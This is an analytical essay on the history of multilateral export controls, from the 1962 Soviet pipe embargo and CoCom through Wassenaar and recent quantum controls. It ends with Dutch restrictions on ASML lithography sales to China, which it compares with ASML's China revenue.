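The 1962 pipe embargo is the clearest test in the Cold War record because several countries received the same request about the same product at the same time. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large-diameter steel pipe for the Friendship oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would block it in CoCom.

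The West German government made companies cancel contracts they had already signed for the pipe, which caused an outcry among German businesses. Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The OTA attributes the difference to Washington's greater political leverage over Bonn. The Soviet Union found other suppliers and built up its own pipe industry, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year.

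This is strong evidence against the strict version of the exposure claim. West Germany's firms had just won orders, and its government used its own legal power to ban the sales anyway, at those firms' expense. A single ban on one product may be a poor example of joining, but the exposure claim is most plausible at the level of products. Britain and Italy do fit the claim, since their firms had sales to make and their governments stayed out. West Germany seems to have acted differently because it depended more on the United States.

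Over the following two decades the allies' trade with the Soviet bloc grew but remained a small part of their total trade. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article by Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind in the *Texas National Security Review*, trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' overall trade. Lind and Mastanduno found that there was still constant friction because Europe relied on some Soviet imports, the Soviet Union was a major market for particular firms, and European governments believed that trade would improve relations with the East.

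The low figure might explain why CoCom lasted so long, since no member ever had to give up a large part of its economy. Or it might show that national trade shares are a poor guide to how governments behave, because a few companies with big contracts can matter more to a cabinet than the other 90 per cent of trade. The 1982 pipeline dispute favours the second interpretation.

West European firms had contracts to supply a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, then extended them to foreign firms using American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend," and the French foreign minister accused Washington of declaring economic warfare on its allies. Extraterritorial controls make it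 easier for other governments to join only if firms obey them, and European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts. Washington dropped the sanctions in November 1982.

The same governments were tightening other controls at the time. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they agreed to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions for embargoed goods. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. Over the next three years members added dry docks, robotics, software, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and some machine tools to the lists, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. They would not add oil and gas equipment, although Washington wanted them to after the events in Poland. Members settled a ten-year argument about computers by taking the less powerful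 ones off the list.

France is the most useful example because it moved both toward and away from Washington's position within about a year. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the "Farewell" papers, which listed the Western technology that Moscow wanted. The government then gave its national defence secretariat permanent responsibility for the problem. By 1986 French companies were, if anything, too careful about exports to the Warsaw Pact, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, which record visits to eleven countries that year. Yet in 1982 France defied Washington over the Soviet gas pipeline.

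France's alliance ties and its view of the Soviet Union can hardly have changed much in those months, so they cannot explain the difference. The products, however, were different. The pipeline equipment was worth large contracts and had little direct military use, while the technology on the Soviet shopping lists had a great deal. Members resisted where sales were large, which fits the exposure claim's fourth prediction, but they also resisted where the security benefit was small, so the pipeline case fits both explanations.

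The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair better separates the influence of trade from that of military importance. In 1983 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, broke CoCom's rules by supplying the Soviet Union with advanced computer-controlled milling equipment. The equipment was very important militarily because Soviet shipyards used it to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

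Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in violation of the rules. Toshiba could therefore expect that refusing again would lose it the order without keeping the technology from Moscow. The French government defended the earlier French sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

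When the affair became public in 1987, governments reacted quickly. France and Norway stiffened their penalties for illegal exports and Japan took similar steps, according to *U.S. Seeks Support for Strengthening Of Export Controls at Cocom Meeting*, a press report from January 1988. Their firms were still interested in the Soviet market, but the scandal had made the military damage obvious and made it riskier to look lax, especially to Washington.

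### Why states outside CoCom adopted controls

Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Ireland stayed out of CoCom because they were neutral or wanted to appear neutral. Other non-members, such as Singapore and South Korea, were not making advanced goods when CoCom began. The United States had long-standing quiet arrangements with Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the technologies on the CoCom lists. In the 1980s CoCom began to recruit such countries more systematically, and its members divided up the countries to approach.

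According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), CoCom asked cooperating countries outside its membership to issue import certificates, control re-exports of goods from CoCom members, control their own exports of the same kinds of goods, allow checks on buyers, and help with enforcement. In return, American law offered them some or all of the simplified export licences available to CoCom members. American officials used these benefits as bargaining chips, promising to grant them in stages as each country did its part.

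| Country | First US licensing benefit | Benefits held in 1990, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |
| South Korea | Due late 1990 | 2 due |

Four of the six countries received their first benefits within five months of each other in 1987. Their economies and their trade with the Soviet bloc were very different, so their exposure is unlikely to have shrunk at the same time. These are the dates of Washington's decisions, however, and some of the countries had acted earlier. Sweden began certifying the end use of sensitive American computers in 1982, after a diversion scandal. Austria passed a new export control law at the end of 1984. In August 1987 it agreed with the United States to improve customs cooperation, as Kochinke reported that year in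 *Austrian Cooperation Produces Lifting of U.S. Trade Restrictions*.

The agreements mostly required little of the countries. The National Academies' earlier assessment found that no agreement came close to meeting the American criteria, and that most left the goods a neutral country made itself uncontrolled. Austria's system, for instance, copied whatever restrictions the country of origin had placed on a shipment. An Austrian dealer could no longer pass an American computer on to Hungary, but an Austrian factory could generally go on selling its own machines there. These countries largely promised to stop others from sending restricted goods through them. This fits the earlier argument that states tend to accept agreements that require few changes, and it means that most of the agreements provide little evidence about whether a country will restrict its own firms' sales.

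Direct evidence on their exposure to Eastern trade is patchy. In 1989 Switzerland handled 20,000 export licence requests, of which fewer than 2,000 concerned the Soviet Union or Eastern Europe, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, based on visits in 1990. Licence counts do not measure trade, but these suggest that the East was a small part of Swiss business in controlled goods. South Korea's direct trade with the Soviet Union was negligible in 1986. Finland was the exception, as the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of its exports in the early 1980s. That share had fallen to around 15 per cent by 1987, partly because Finland bartered its goods for Soviet oil and the oil price had collapsed.

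Finland's trade with the Soviet Union shrank before it cooperated, which fits the exposure claim. But Finland was still among the most exposed countries in the West when it cooperated. The Soviet Union took 15 per cent of its exports, a larger share than almost any CoCom member sold to the entire Soviet bloc. Finland also received as many benefits as Switzerland did. It gained easier access to American technology and, if its agreement was like the others, mainly had to promise not to pass that technology on.

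South Korea's case suggests that low exposure is not enough to make a country adopt controls. It had almost no trade with the Soviet Union to lose, it feared North Korea, which Moscow armed, and it depended on the United States for its defence. Yet in 1986 it controlled only military equipment, and officials told American visitors that it made nothing sensitive, although a few Korean companies were by then producing memory chips at the lower edge of the CoCom lists. Korea signed a memorandum of understanding with Washington in 1987, and its parliament ratified it in 1989. In 1990 Korean officials described Eastern Europe as a possible new market for cheap consumer goods and medium technology. Visitors that year saw detailed plans for export controls but few signs that anyone was carrying them out. Korea's moves towards controls followed American pressure and its emergence as a possible supplier,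 and their timing had little to do with its trade with the target.

Singapore also wanted compensation. In early 1986 its government was resisting an American draft agreement. An article in Singapore's *Business Times*, which the visitors suspected had been timed for their arrival, complained that the United States had offered no better treatment in return and that the terms would put Singapore at a disadvantage against its competitors. Singapore agreed after Washington offered some of what it wanted, and in October 1987 it received two licensing benefits. The published record does not show whether these benefits changed its mind.

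American licences were valuable to some of these countries. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, another press report from January 1988, estimated that planned reforms could spare trustworthy non-allies such as Sweden and Switzerland about 10,000 American licences a year. Swedish executives told a National Academies panel that they disliked the American rules on re-exports but would obey them because the United States was too important a market to lose. They were also looking for ways to stop using American parts in their products, as were companies in most of the European countries the panel visited. The United States loses this kind of leverage as firms learn to do without its parts.

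The most surprising recruits were former targets of the controls. By 1991 Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had signed agreements to prevent the diversion of Western technology, and the allies were relaxing their controls on all three, according to a statement by President Bush in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). All three had been among the Soviet Union's largest trading partners. They agreed to guard Western technology because they wanted access to it.

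By then West European officials no longer believed that the Soviet Union would invade, and Germany in particular saw the East as a market. Members cut the control lists heavily in 1990 and 1991 and closed CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires much less of its members.

### The four predictions

The first prediction was that a state's sales of the controlled product fall before it joins the controls. In its strict form this is false, because West Germany banned pipe sales in 1962 after its firms had signed contracts, and CoCom's members lengthened their lists in 1951 while their exports to the East were rising. CoCom's founding gives the prediction some support, since trade with the East was then far below its pre-war level, but the members expected it to recover.

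If the hypothesis holds, states with steady or rising exposure should also have stayed out. Britain, Italy and Japan did so in the pipe case, as did most of Western Europe over the gas pipeline, but West Germany joined the pipe embargo in 1962. South Korea had little to lose by joining, yet it stayed out for more than three decades. This counts against the weak version of the hypothesis, that low or falling exposure makes joining more likely. One case cannot settle a question about probabilities, but South Korea is a large exception.

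The prediction about order cannot be tested with this record, because CoCom's first eleven members all joined within a few months in 1949 and 1950, and most of the non-members signed up in a rush, on a timetable that Washington largely set.

The fourth prediction, that members resist extending controls to goods they still sell in volume, fits the CoCom record best. Britain and Japan pushed to open the Chinese market, and the allies refused to restrict oil and gas equipment and took ordinary computers off the control list. But as noted in the first section, this resistance does not show that sales have to fall before governments act. The goods members resisted controlling also tended to be less dangerous, which could explain some of the resistance.

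The Cold War record is also a limited test because no CoCom member depended on Soviet trade as heavily as Japan, South Korea or Germany now depends on trade with China. Low exposure may have helped make CoCom possible, but because all the members shared it, there is almost no way to tell from the record.

### What the archives can show

Historians can now read many American documents from CoCom's early years. Mastanduno's account relies largely on *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of diplomatic papers. Such papers can show who proposed a control, when, and whether the proposal came before or after a fall in trade. That order matters for the exposure claim, and annual trade figures are too coarse to establish it. The papers also show how officials estimated losses, as in the Marshall Plan figures.

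American sources are weaker evidence of why other governments acted. Much of what Mastanduno cites on European preferences comes from such sources, including a telegram from the US ambassador in Paris and a report by the American aid agency. An ally worried about its exporters had good reason to tell Washington it was worried about provoking Moscow, and an ambassador might have reported either concern. To know which weighed more, a historian would need the allies' own cabinet papers, and even those record only the arguments ministers chose to make to one another.

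CoCom's secrecy makes this worse. Members never published the results of their list reviews, so researchers estimated the length of the lists partly by interviewing officials and comparing the members' national lists. The most sensitive cases often never reached the committee because governments preferred to settle them directly at the highest level, as they did when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

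Governments also gave reasons that their partners did not believe. In 1973 the West German firm Kraftwerkunion agreed on the economic terms of a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975. In March 1976 West Germany said the project had failed because the two sides could not agree on supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many people suspected that the American objections were the real reason, since West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing it. German officials and businessmen later disagreed about whether CoCom had approved the deal.

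Sales that firms gave up are very hard to observe. Japanese companies consulted their trade ministry before applying for a licence and seldom applied if they expected a refusal, so the ministry hardly ever refused one. Counting refusals would therefore make it seem that Japan had no sales to give up. Researchers can also overestimate the sales that firms gave up if illegal exports go undetected. After visiting Japan in early 1986, the American panel reported no evidence that the Japanese had ever shipped forbidden technology directly to the Warsaw Pact, although Toshiba's milling machines had gone to the Soviet Union two or three years before.

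## The Wassenaar Arrangement and commitments that cost little

CoCom's members decided in November 1993 to close the committee before they had settled on a replacement. It shut on 31 March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement began only in July 1996. In the meantime, members applied the old controls at their own discretion, and some people called the gap "NoCom".

Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, attributes CoCom's closure to several causes. Governments were increasingly worried about their firms' ability to compete abroad, many resented American dominance of the committee, and Washington had come to think that the embargo was slowing market reform in Russia and China. One journalist wrote that Germany demanded the closure, while American diplomats traced it to a summit between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993. If Germany did push for it, the exposure claim's reasoning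 applies in reverse, since a government that expected to sell more in the East wanted fewer controls. But the end of the Soviet threat could explain the change by itself.

### What members promise

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding rules, the *Initial Elements* (1996), members control everything on two common lists, one of weapons and one of goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states." Each government alone decides whether to license a sale. If one member refuses a licence, another may still sell the same item to the same buyer, and need only tell the other members within 60 days if the refusal came in the previous three years.

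Unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar's members cannot block one another's sales of controlled goods. They still must all agree to change the lists or admit a new member, a rule kept from CoCom that later caused trouble.

A member that lists a machine therefore promises only to require a licence for it, not to refuse one. Pryor (2016), in *Beyond Economics and Security*, quotes the analyst Segal, who wrote in 2004 that European and Japanese governments had approved sales to China of chipmaking equipment at least two generations more advanced than the Wassenaar limit. These governments had the matching legal control that counts here as joining, yet their firms kept selling. Even reporting was incomplete at first. Only half the members submitted data on dual-use goods for the first exchange in September 1996, though more did so the following March.

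### Why states joined

The arrangement's 33 founding states included CoCom's old members, other countries that had cooperated with CoCom, and several of its former targets. It now has 42 members, including Russia and India, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports that China applied in the 2000s but that its application stalled because members distrusted its record on arms proliferation.

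The arrangement names no target, so it is hard to say whose trade should have shrunk. The founders informally treated Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as dangerous, and Russia had a lot to lose in Iran, where it had contracts to supply submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The talks deadlocked over these contracts in December 1994. The United States wanted Russia to give them up and was reportedly ready to go ahead without Russia. The Europeans thought an arrangement without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate, and they and Japan were willing to admit Russia first and deal with Iran afterwards. The United States agreed to Russia's participation in June 1995.

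Russia then held up the first full meeting, in April 1996, over when a member should report approving a sale that another member had refused. The other delegations wanted members to report when they issued the licence, while Russia wanted to report after the sale. According to one press report, Russia also insisted on using other countries' refusals as leads for its own salesmen, which would have made the arrangement a help to backfilling. Russia gave way in July.

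Russia's sales to Iran had not shrunk before it sought to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, which contradicts the strict version of the exposure claim. But this counterexample is weak, because membership did not oblige Russia to refuse any sale. The case fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues, described earlier, that states readily sign agreements that require little of them.

Lipson considers other explanations of why states joined. Realists expect states to cooperate against a common threat or because a dominant state makes them. But Wassenaar's members could not agree on what the threat was, and Lipson doubted that the United States could still punish its richer allies, since a trade war would have hurt it too. Neoliberals expect states to bargain for mutual gains, and better access to Western technology was a strong incentive. Bulgaria, for example, lobbied hard for admission after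 it was first refused. But members disagreed about what problem they were solving. The Americans worried about cheating and wanted monitoring, while the Europeans thought that national policies mainly needed harmonising. Lipson argues that neoliberal theory cannot explain where such views come from.

Constructivists hold that shared norms and states' ideas of their own identity shape what states want. In the early 1990s, for example, Russia's leaders wanted their country to belong to the Western community of states. Lipson concluded that security and economic interests both played a part, but that norms and identity mattered more than traditional security analyses predict.

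Lipson's evidence is a single case, and he argues largely from what other theories leave unexplained. Low cost could explain some of that, since a government can easily join to look like a responsible member of the international community when it gives up no sales. Lipson also notes that states accept tighter limits on goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and he attributes this to stronger norms against those weapons. But trade in ordinary arms and goods with both civilian and military uses is probably much larger, so lost sales might also explain the difference.

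### Surveillance software, 2013 to 2016

A commitment that seems to demand little when governments make it can prove burdensome when they write it into law. In December 2013 Wassenaar's 41 members agreed unanimously to control software for breaking into computers and systems for monitoring internet traffic. Britain and France had proposed the controls after it emerged that Western surveillance products had contributed to human rights abuses in Egypt, Syria, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the Arab Spring. According to Pryor, the European Union put the controls into its own law in 2014 without much fuss.

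In 2015 the US Commerce Department took the unusual step of inviting public comments on its draft rule. Google, Microsoft, the security firm Symantec, members of Congress and civil society groups objected that the rule would harm internet freedom and security research. Security researchers study and share the same kinds of code that attackers use. In March 2016 the Commerce and State departments said they would propose removing the controls at the next Wassenaar meeting.

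Here the third countries adopted the control and the lead state backed away from it. The American firms' complaint had little to do with the countries whose abuses had prompted the control. A licensing rule on security software can slow a company's work with partners anywhere, so the firms might have objected just as strongly if they had never sold anything to Syria or Bahrain. Their trade with those countries would have been a poor guide to how much the control burdened them.

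Pryor suggests three reasons for the split between the United States and Europe: the design of each country's control system, the strength of its industry, and its view of the threat to human rights. This episode alone does not show how much each one mattered. The American comment procedure gave firms a formal chance to object before the rule took effect, so some of the difference may come from whom each government consulted and when.

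### Quantum and chip controls outside the arrangement

Wassenaar's unanimity requirement became a serious obstacle after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia, which the Europeans had insisted on including, has used its veto against additions to the control lists. SIPRI notes that the process is often slow even without a veto. Members kept discussing controls on quantum computers, chips and industrial 3D printing at Wassenaar, and then adopted them separately.

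Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and governments fear that they will one day break codes. *International Unilateral Export Controls*, a survey by the law firm Akin, and *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), by the German research network DFN, give dates for the first national controls. The table adds dates for later controls.

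| Adopter | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | October 2023 | Published in the EU's official journal |
| France | February 2024 | Adopted |
| Britain | April 2024 | In force |
| Canada | May 2024 | Issued |
| Germany | July 2024 | Issued |
| United States | September 2024 | In force |
| Netherlands (quantum items) | December 2024 | In force |
| European Union | November 2025 | Published |

Japan, Italy and Australia also had matching controls by September 2024, according to Orrick's *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024). Several third countries therefore published their rules before the United States did. These countries had clearly coordinated. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reported that Britain, France, Canada and other countries had set the same threshold of 34 qubits (the basic units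 of a quantum computer) combined with a limit on errors. The British government cited national security and would not elaborate.

The American rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), exempts exports of the newly controlled items from individual licences if they go to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Applications to send the items to China face a presumption of denial. The exemption is compensation in the sense used here. It could also have motivated governments that adopted controls before the American rule, since they may have known it was coming. The bureau described the rule as the product of extensive discussions with international partners.

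Washington had also been pushing the Dutch government to act, as Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Unveil a Measure That Curbs Exports of Quantum Technology* (2024) reported. American pressure is a less convincing explanation for the EU-wide list, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* dates to 14 November 2025. Eight months earlier, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department had reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut its contacts with foreign governments.

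### How much they sold to China

These states had few quantum computer sales to lose. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, described quantum computing as "largely experimental", though it thought quantum sensors and communications were nearing commercial use. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the new permit rule would affect few companies.

The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* describes a study in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies calls the policy "anticipatory containment". Governments usually control mature products first and then the equipment and materials used to make them. With quantum technology, they restricted nearly the whole supply chain before the industry had reached large-scale commercial sales.

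Some suppliers of parts did have Chinese customers. MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, reports that the Chinese company Origin Quantum used German equipment to build its quantum computer. Many quantum computers need dilution refrigerators, which cool them almost to absolute zero. The leading makers are Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain. Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence for a sale, and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences then reportedly bought refrigerators from Bluefors before Finland's controls were fully in place.

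Among chip items, the American rule of September 2024 covers know-how for the newest type of transistor and the patterned plates, or masks, used in EUV lithography. Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines, so they can't have bought many of these masks. But the rule also covers some etching machines and electron microscopes, which they are more likely to have bought.

### What controls on unsold goods can show

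Under the decision rule set out earlier, a country with almost no sales to the target has almost no profit to lose, so its choice depends on the other terms. A government that fears China's military use of quantum computers will join, and so may one that wants the American exemption or wants to please Washington. The exposure claim also predicts that countries with so few sales will join. Because all these explanations predict joining, seeing a country join doesn't help distinguish between them.

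The strict version of the claim fails here because these states joined without any earlier fall in sales. But their trade hardly existed, so it could not have shrunk, and these cases are a poor reason to reject the claim when its underlying logic is intact. They don't support the claim either, because governments that ignored trade entirely could have adopted the same controls. The number of adopters doesn't help, since the EU's list extended controls from the six member states that already had their own to all 27, and many of the others probably make none of the goods.

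Comparing countries that make the same part would be more informative. Britain controlled its refrigerators early and refused a sale, while Finland was slower and its firm, Bluefors, got the order. If Bluefors had much more Chinese business than Britain's Oxford Instruments, that would support the exposure claim, while having less would count against it. One reported sale does not show which firm had more, and Finland may have been slower for legal or administrative reasons.

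The quantum controls show that exposure can be low because a market is new, not only because trade has fallen. Joining costs firms little revenue after they have lost their customers, as the exposure claim holds, but also before they have found any. A lead state that asks early enough therefore doesn't have to wait for trade to shrink. Its partners still give up future sales, and early controls give the target a reason to build its own industry. Within two years of the first quantum controls, Chinese organisations had begun factory production of dilution refrigerators.

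## The Netherlands: ASML's sales to China and the dates of Dutch controls

The quantum controls covered goods that hardly anyone was selling yet. The Dutch government faced a harder choice over lithography machines, because ASML was selling them to China for billions of euros a year. ASML reports its sales by country, so a researcher can compare those to China with the dates when the government tightened the rules.

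### The Dutch decisions

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export an EUV machine to China. After American lobbying it changed its mind, and it has granted no EUV licences for China since 2019. The government needed no new rule to stop sales, because the Wassenaar list already covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, as EUV machines do. A researcher who looks only for new regulations would therefore miss the decision.

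DUV machines needed a new rule. The better ones use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the Wassenaar limit covers only shorter wavelengths. A second Wassenaar test uses the smallest feature a machine can print, but CSIS points out that the formula ignores the gain from exposing the same layer several times. Russia's veto ruled out adding the machines to the list.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own firms' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China before any ally had agreed to follow. According to CSIS, it did not wait because Chinese firms, expecting controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. The second reason resembles Martin's account of sanctions, in which a leader's own sacrifice makes its requests more credible.

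The Dutch government had resisted controls on DUV machines, agreeing with ASML that the company had given up enough with EUV. But in late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reached what officials called an "understanding" with Washington, rather than a "deal", because details remained open. According to CSIS's sources, the two countries agreed to restrict advanced lithography exports and to stop their firms from taking over sales that American firms had given up. All three governments kept the terms quiet, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

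Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced the new control in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. The government published the regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export ASML's immersion machines from the model NXT:2000i upwards. Three days after publication, China announced that it would also require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. That step was aimed at least as much at the United States as at the Netherlands.

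ASML could still ship some of the restricted machines until the end of 2023 under licences it already held. On 1 January 2024 it disclosed that the government had partly revoked one of these licences, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. In September 2024 Reinette Klever, who had become trade minister that July, extended the licence requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. In January 2025 she announced another extension, to certain measuring and inspection tools, which took effect in April.

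These dates show when the government announced its decisions, which may not be when it made them. CSIS notes that the Dutch can move from judging applications case by case to refusing nearly all of them without publishing the change. The government may therefore have joined the controls in practice at any time between January and September 2023.

### ASML's sales to China

ASML reports both system sales, which come from machines, and total sales, which also include upgrades, spare parts and maintenance. In 2025 machines brought in €24.5 billion, and upgrades, parts and maintenance brought in €8.2 billion. China's share of system sales is higher than its share of total sales, and press reports often switch between the two shares.

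The table shows both beside the Dutch decisions. The euro amounts for 2018 to 2020 come from ASML's 2020 annual report, and those for 2023 to 2025 come from ASML (2025). Sales to China were about €2.7 billion in 2021 and €2.9 billion in 2022, out of total sales of €18.6 billion and €21.2 billion (ASML, 2023).

| Year | Sales to China (€ million) | Share of total sales | Share of system sales | Dutch decision |
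|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,843 | 17% | – | Grants an EUV licence |
| 2019 | 1,378 | 12% | – | Stops granting EUV licences |
| 2020 | 2,324 | 17% | – | – |
| 2021 | about 2,700 | 15% | – | – |
| 2022 | about 2,900 | 14% | – | – |
| 2023 | 7,252 | 26% | 29% | Understanding in January, DUV rule in force in September |
| 2024 | 10,195 | 36% | 41% | Adds two immersion models |
| 2025 | 9,520 | 29% | 33% | Adds measuring and inspection tools |

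The system shares for 2024 and 2025 appear in ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The 2023 figure comes from an AI-generated timeline beside Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), which mixes the two measures. It puts China's share of revenue at 29, 36 and 33 per cent for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the first and last figures are shares of system sales and the middle one is a share of total sales. The series therefore shows a fall of only three points in 2025, when the share fell by seven or eight points on either consistent measure. The 29 per cent of total sales for 2025 is slightly above the 27 per cent from CSIS in the first section.

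The table counts sales by the location of the factory, so its figures for China include machines for plants there that belong to foreign chipmakers such as Samsung and SK Hynix. ASML's sales to Chinese-owned buyers are therefore smaller than the table's figures, and the Dutch government has less reason to refuse sales to the foreign-owned plants. The figures also lag behind customers' decisions, because ASML records most revenue when it delivers a machine, often more than a year after the order.

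The Netherlands introduced and tightened its controls while ASML's sales to China were growing. When the Dutch reached an agreement with the United States, China made up about a seventh of ASML's sales. Sales to China then rose to two and a half times their previous level in one year and grew another 41 per cent the next. ASML's sales outside China were about the same in 2024 as in 2022, so China accounted for almost all of the company's growth. Over those two years the government put its first DUV rule into force, partly revoked a licence and extended the rule to more machines.

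### Why sales surged after the agreement

Many of the machines ASML delivered to China in 2023 had been ordered earlier. ASML could not build machines fast enough in 2021 and 2022, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in 2023 that it had delivered well under half of what Chinese customers had ordered over the previous two years. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed their deliveries, ASML used the spare capacity to fill Chinese orders. According to Caixin's timeline, China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. New demand cannot explain such a fast rise, because the machines have long waiting times.

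China's share of ASML's sales was modest in 2022 partly because ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders, which were more than twice as large as its deliveries to China. A government that asked ASML about its order book in late 2022 would have seen far more exposure to China than one that read the annual report.

The delay before the controls began also mattered. The Dutch rule took effect seven months after the understanding, and ASML had four more months to ship under existing licences. Chinese buyers knew roughly what was coming and had good reason to take delivery before then. Buyers of other firms' tools also took delivery early, as the first section described.

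Stockpiling cannot explain all of ASML's sales to China, because sales should then have collapsed once the rules applied. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about 25 per cent of its sales that year, but the share was higher. Caixin compares the forecast with China's 33 per cent share of system sales. If ASML was forecasting total sales, as it was for 2026, the right comparison is with 29 per cent, and the forecast was four points too low instead of eight. In ASML's *Financial performance*, Dassen writes that the company's DUV business in China was stronger than expected, while demand for mainstream chips remained weak elsewhere. Chinese firms were adding capacity for older chips, and the Dutch rules do not cover many of the machines used to make them. Some buyers may also have been stockpiling ahead of the next round of controls.

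Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* attributes the 2025 fall in ASML's sales to China to American and Dutch export rules. ASML's sales by machine type give this explanation little support. Worldwide sales of immersion machines, which the Dutch rules restrict, rose 7 per cent to €10.3 billion, while sales of KrF machines, an older type of DUV equipment that the rules do not cover, halved to €1.0 billion. If controls had been the main cause, one would expect the reverse. This evidence is indirect because ASML does not break these figures down by country.

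China's share of ASML's sales fell mostly because sales elsewhere grew. In 2025, ASML's sales to China fell by 7 per cent, while its sales to everyone else rose by 28 per cent as chipmakers expanded for AI. If sales to China had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share would still have fallen from 36 to about 31 per cent. In euros, ASML's sales to China in 2025 were still more than three times their 2022 level.

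### EUV: one lost order

Refusing EUV licences did not reduce ASML's existing sales in China, because the company had never delivered an EUV machine there. The EUV decision resembles the quantum controls in this respect and provides equally little evidence about whether trade must shrink before a government acts.

ASML did have an order from China, however, reportedly for one EUV machine. The 18 EUV machines it sold in 2018 cost €104 million on average. One more would have been worth about 6 per cent of its sales to China that year and 1 per cent of its total sales, so losing the order to satisfy Washington would have cost it little. The cost in later sales was probably much larger. ASML sold €29 billion of EUV machines from 2023 to 2025, and if Chinese firms had bought a tenth as much as everyone else, they would have added €2.9 billion. This would have been hard to foresee in 2019, when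 ASML's worldwide EUV sales were under €3 billion a year.

The fall in ASML's sales to China in 2019 gives the exposure claim little support. Sales fell by a quarter that year, when the government withheld the licence, but the fall was in machines the licence did not cover, and ASML's sales to memory-chip makers worldwide almost halved in the same year. Sales to China rebounded by 69 per cent in 2020, and the government did not change its EUV decision.

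### Full order books

Joining in January 2023 cost little, more because of ASML's other customers than because of China. In its results of 25 January, days before the understanding, ASML (2023) reported €6.3 billion of new orders for the last quarter of 2022, almost equal to its sales that quarter. It expected sales to grow by more than 25 per cent in 2023. Its undelivered orders were worth about €40 billion, nearly two years' revenue at the 2022 rate.

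Under the decision rule set out earlier, a country loses little profit if its firms can sell the restricted machines to other buyers. At ASML's gross margin of 50.5 per cent, its 2022 sales to China earned about €1.5 billion in gross profit. The export controls would cover only part of those sales, and sales to waiting customers would offset part of the loss. In March, after Schreinemacher's letter, ASML said it expected no material effect on its outlook for 2023 or its longer-term plans.

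The Dutch government extended the controls in September 2024, a year in which ASML's sales outside China fell by 11 per cent and its sales to Taiwan almost halved. ASML's gross profit from China, at the company's average margin, had reached about €5.2 billion. This suggests that full order books were not the main reason for joining, since the government should otherwise have grown more reluctant as they emptied.

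The test is weaker than it looks because ASML still had €43.3 billion of undelivered orders at the end of 2024, mainly for immersion and EUV machines. But many of those orders were for later years, and weak demand for mainstream chips outside China would have made it harder to find another buyer for a DUV machine refused export to China. Joining the controls had become more expensive than in January 2023, though nobody outside ASML can say by how much.

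### American pressure

The Dutch decisions follow American ones more closely than they follow ASML's sales. The understanding and the first DUV rule came after the American controls of October 2022. In October 2023 the United States used an extraterritorial control to require American licences for NXT:1970i and 1980i machines going to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch began requiring their own licences for the same two models 11 months later. The Dutch extension announced in January 2025 came six weeks after an American package on chipmaking tools.

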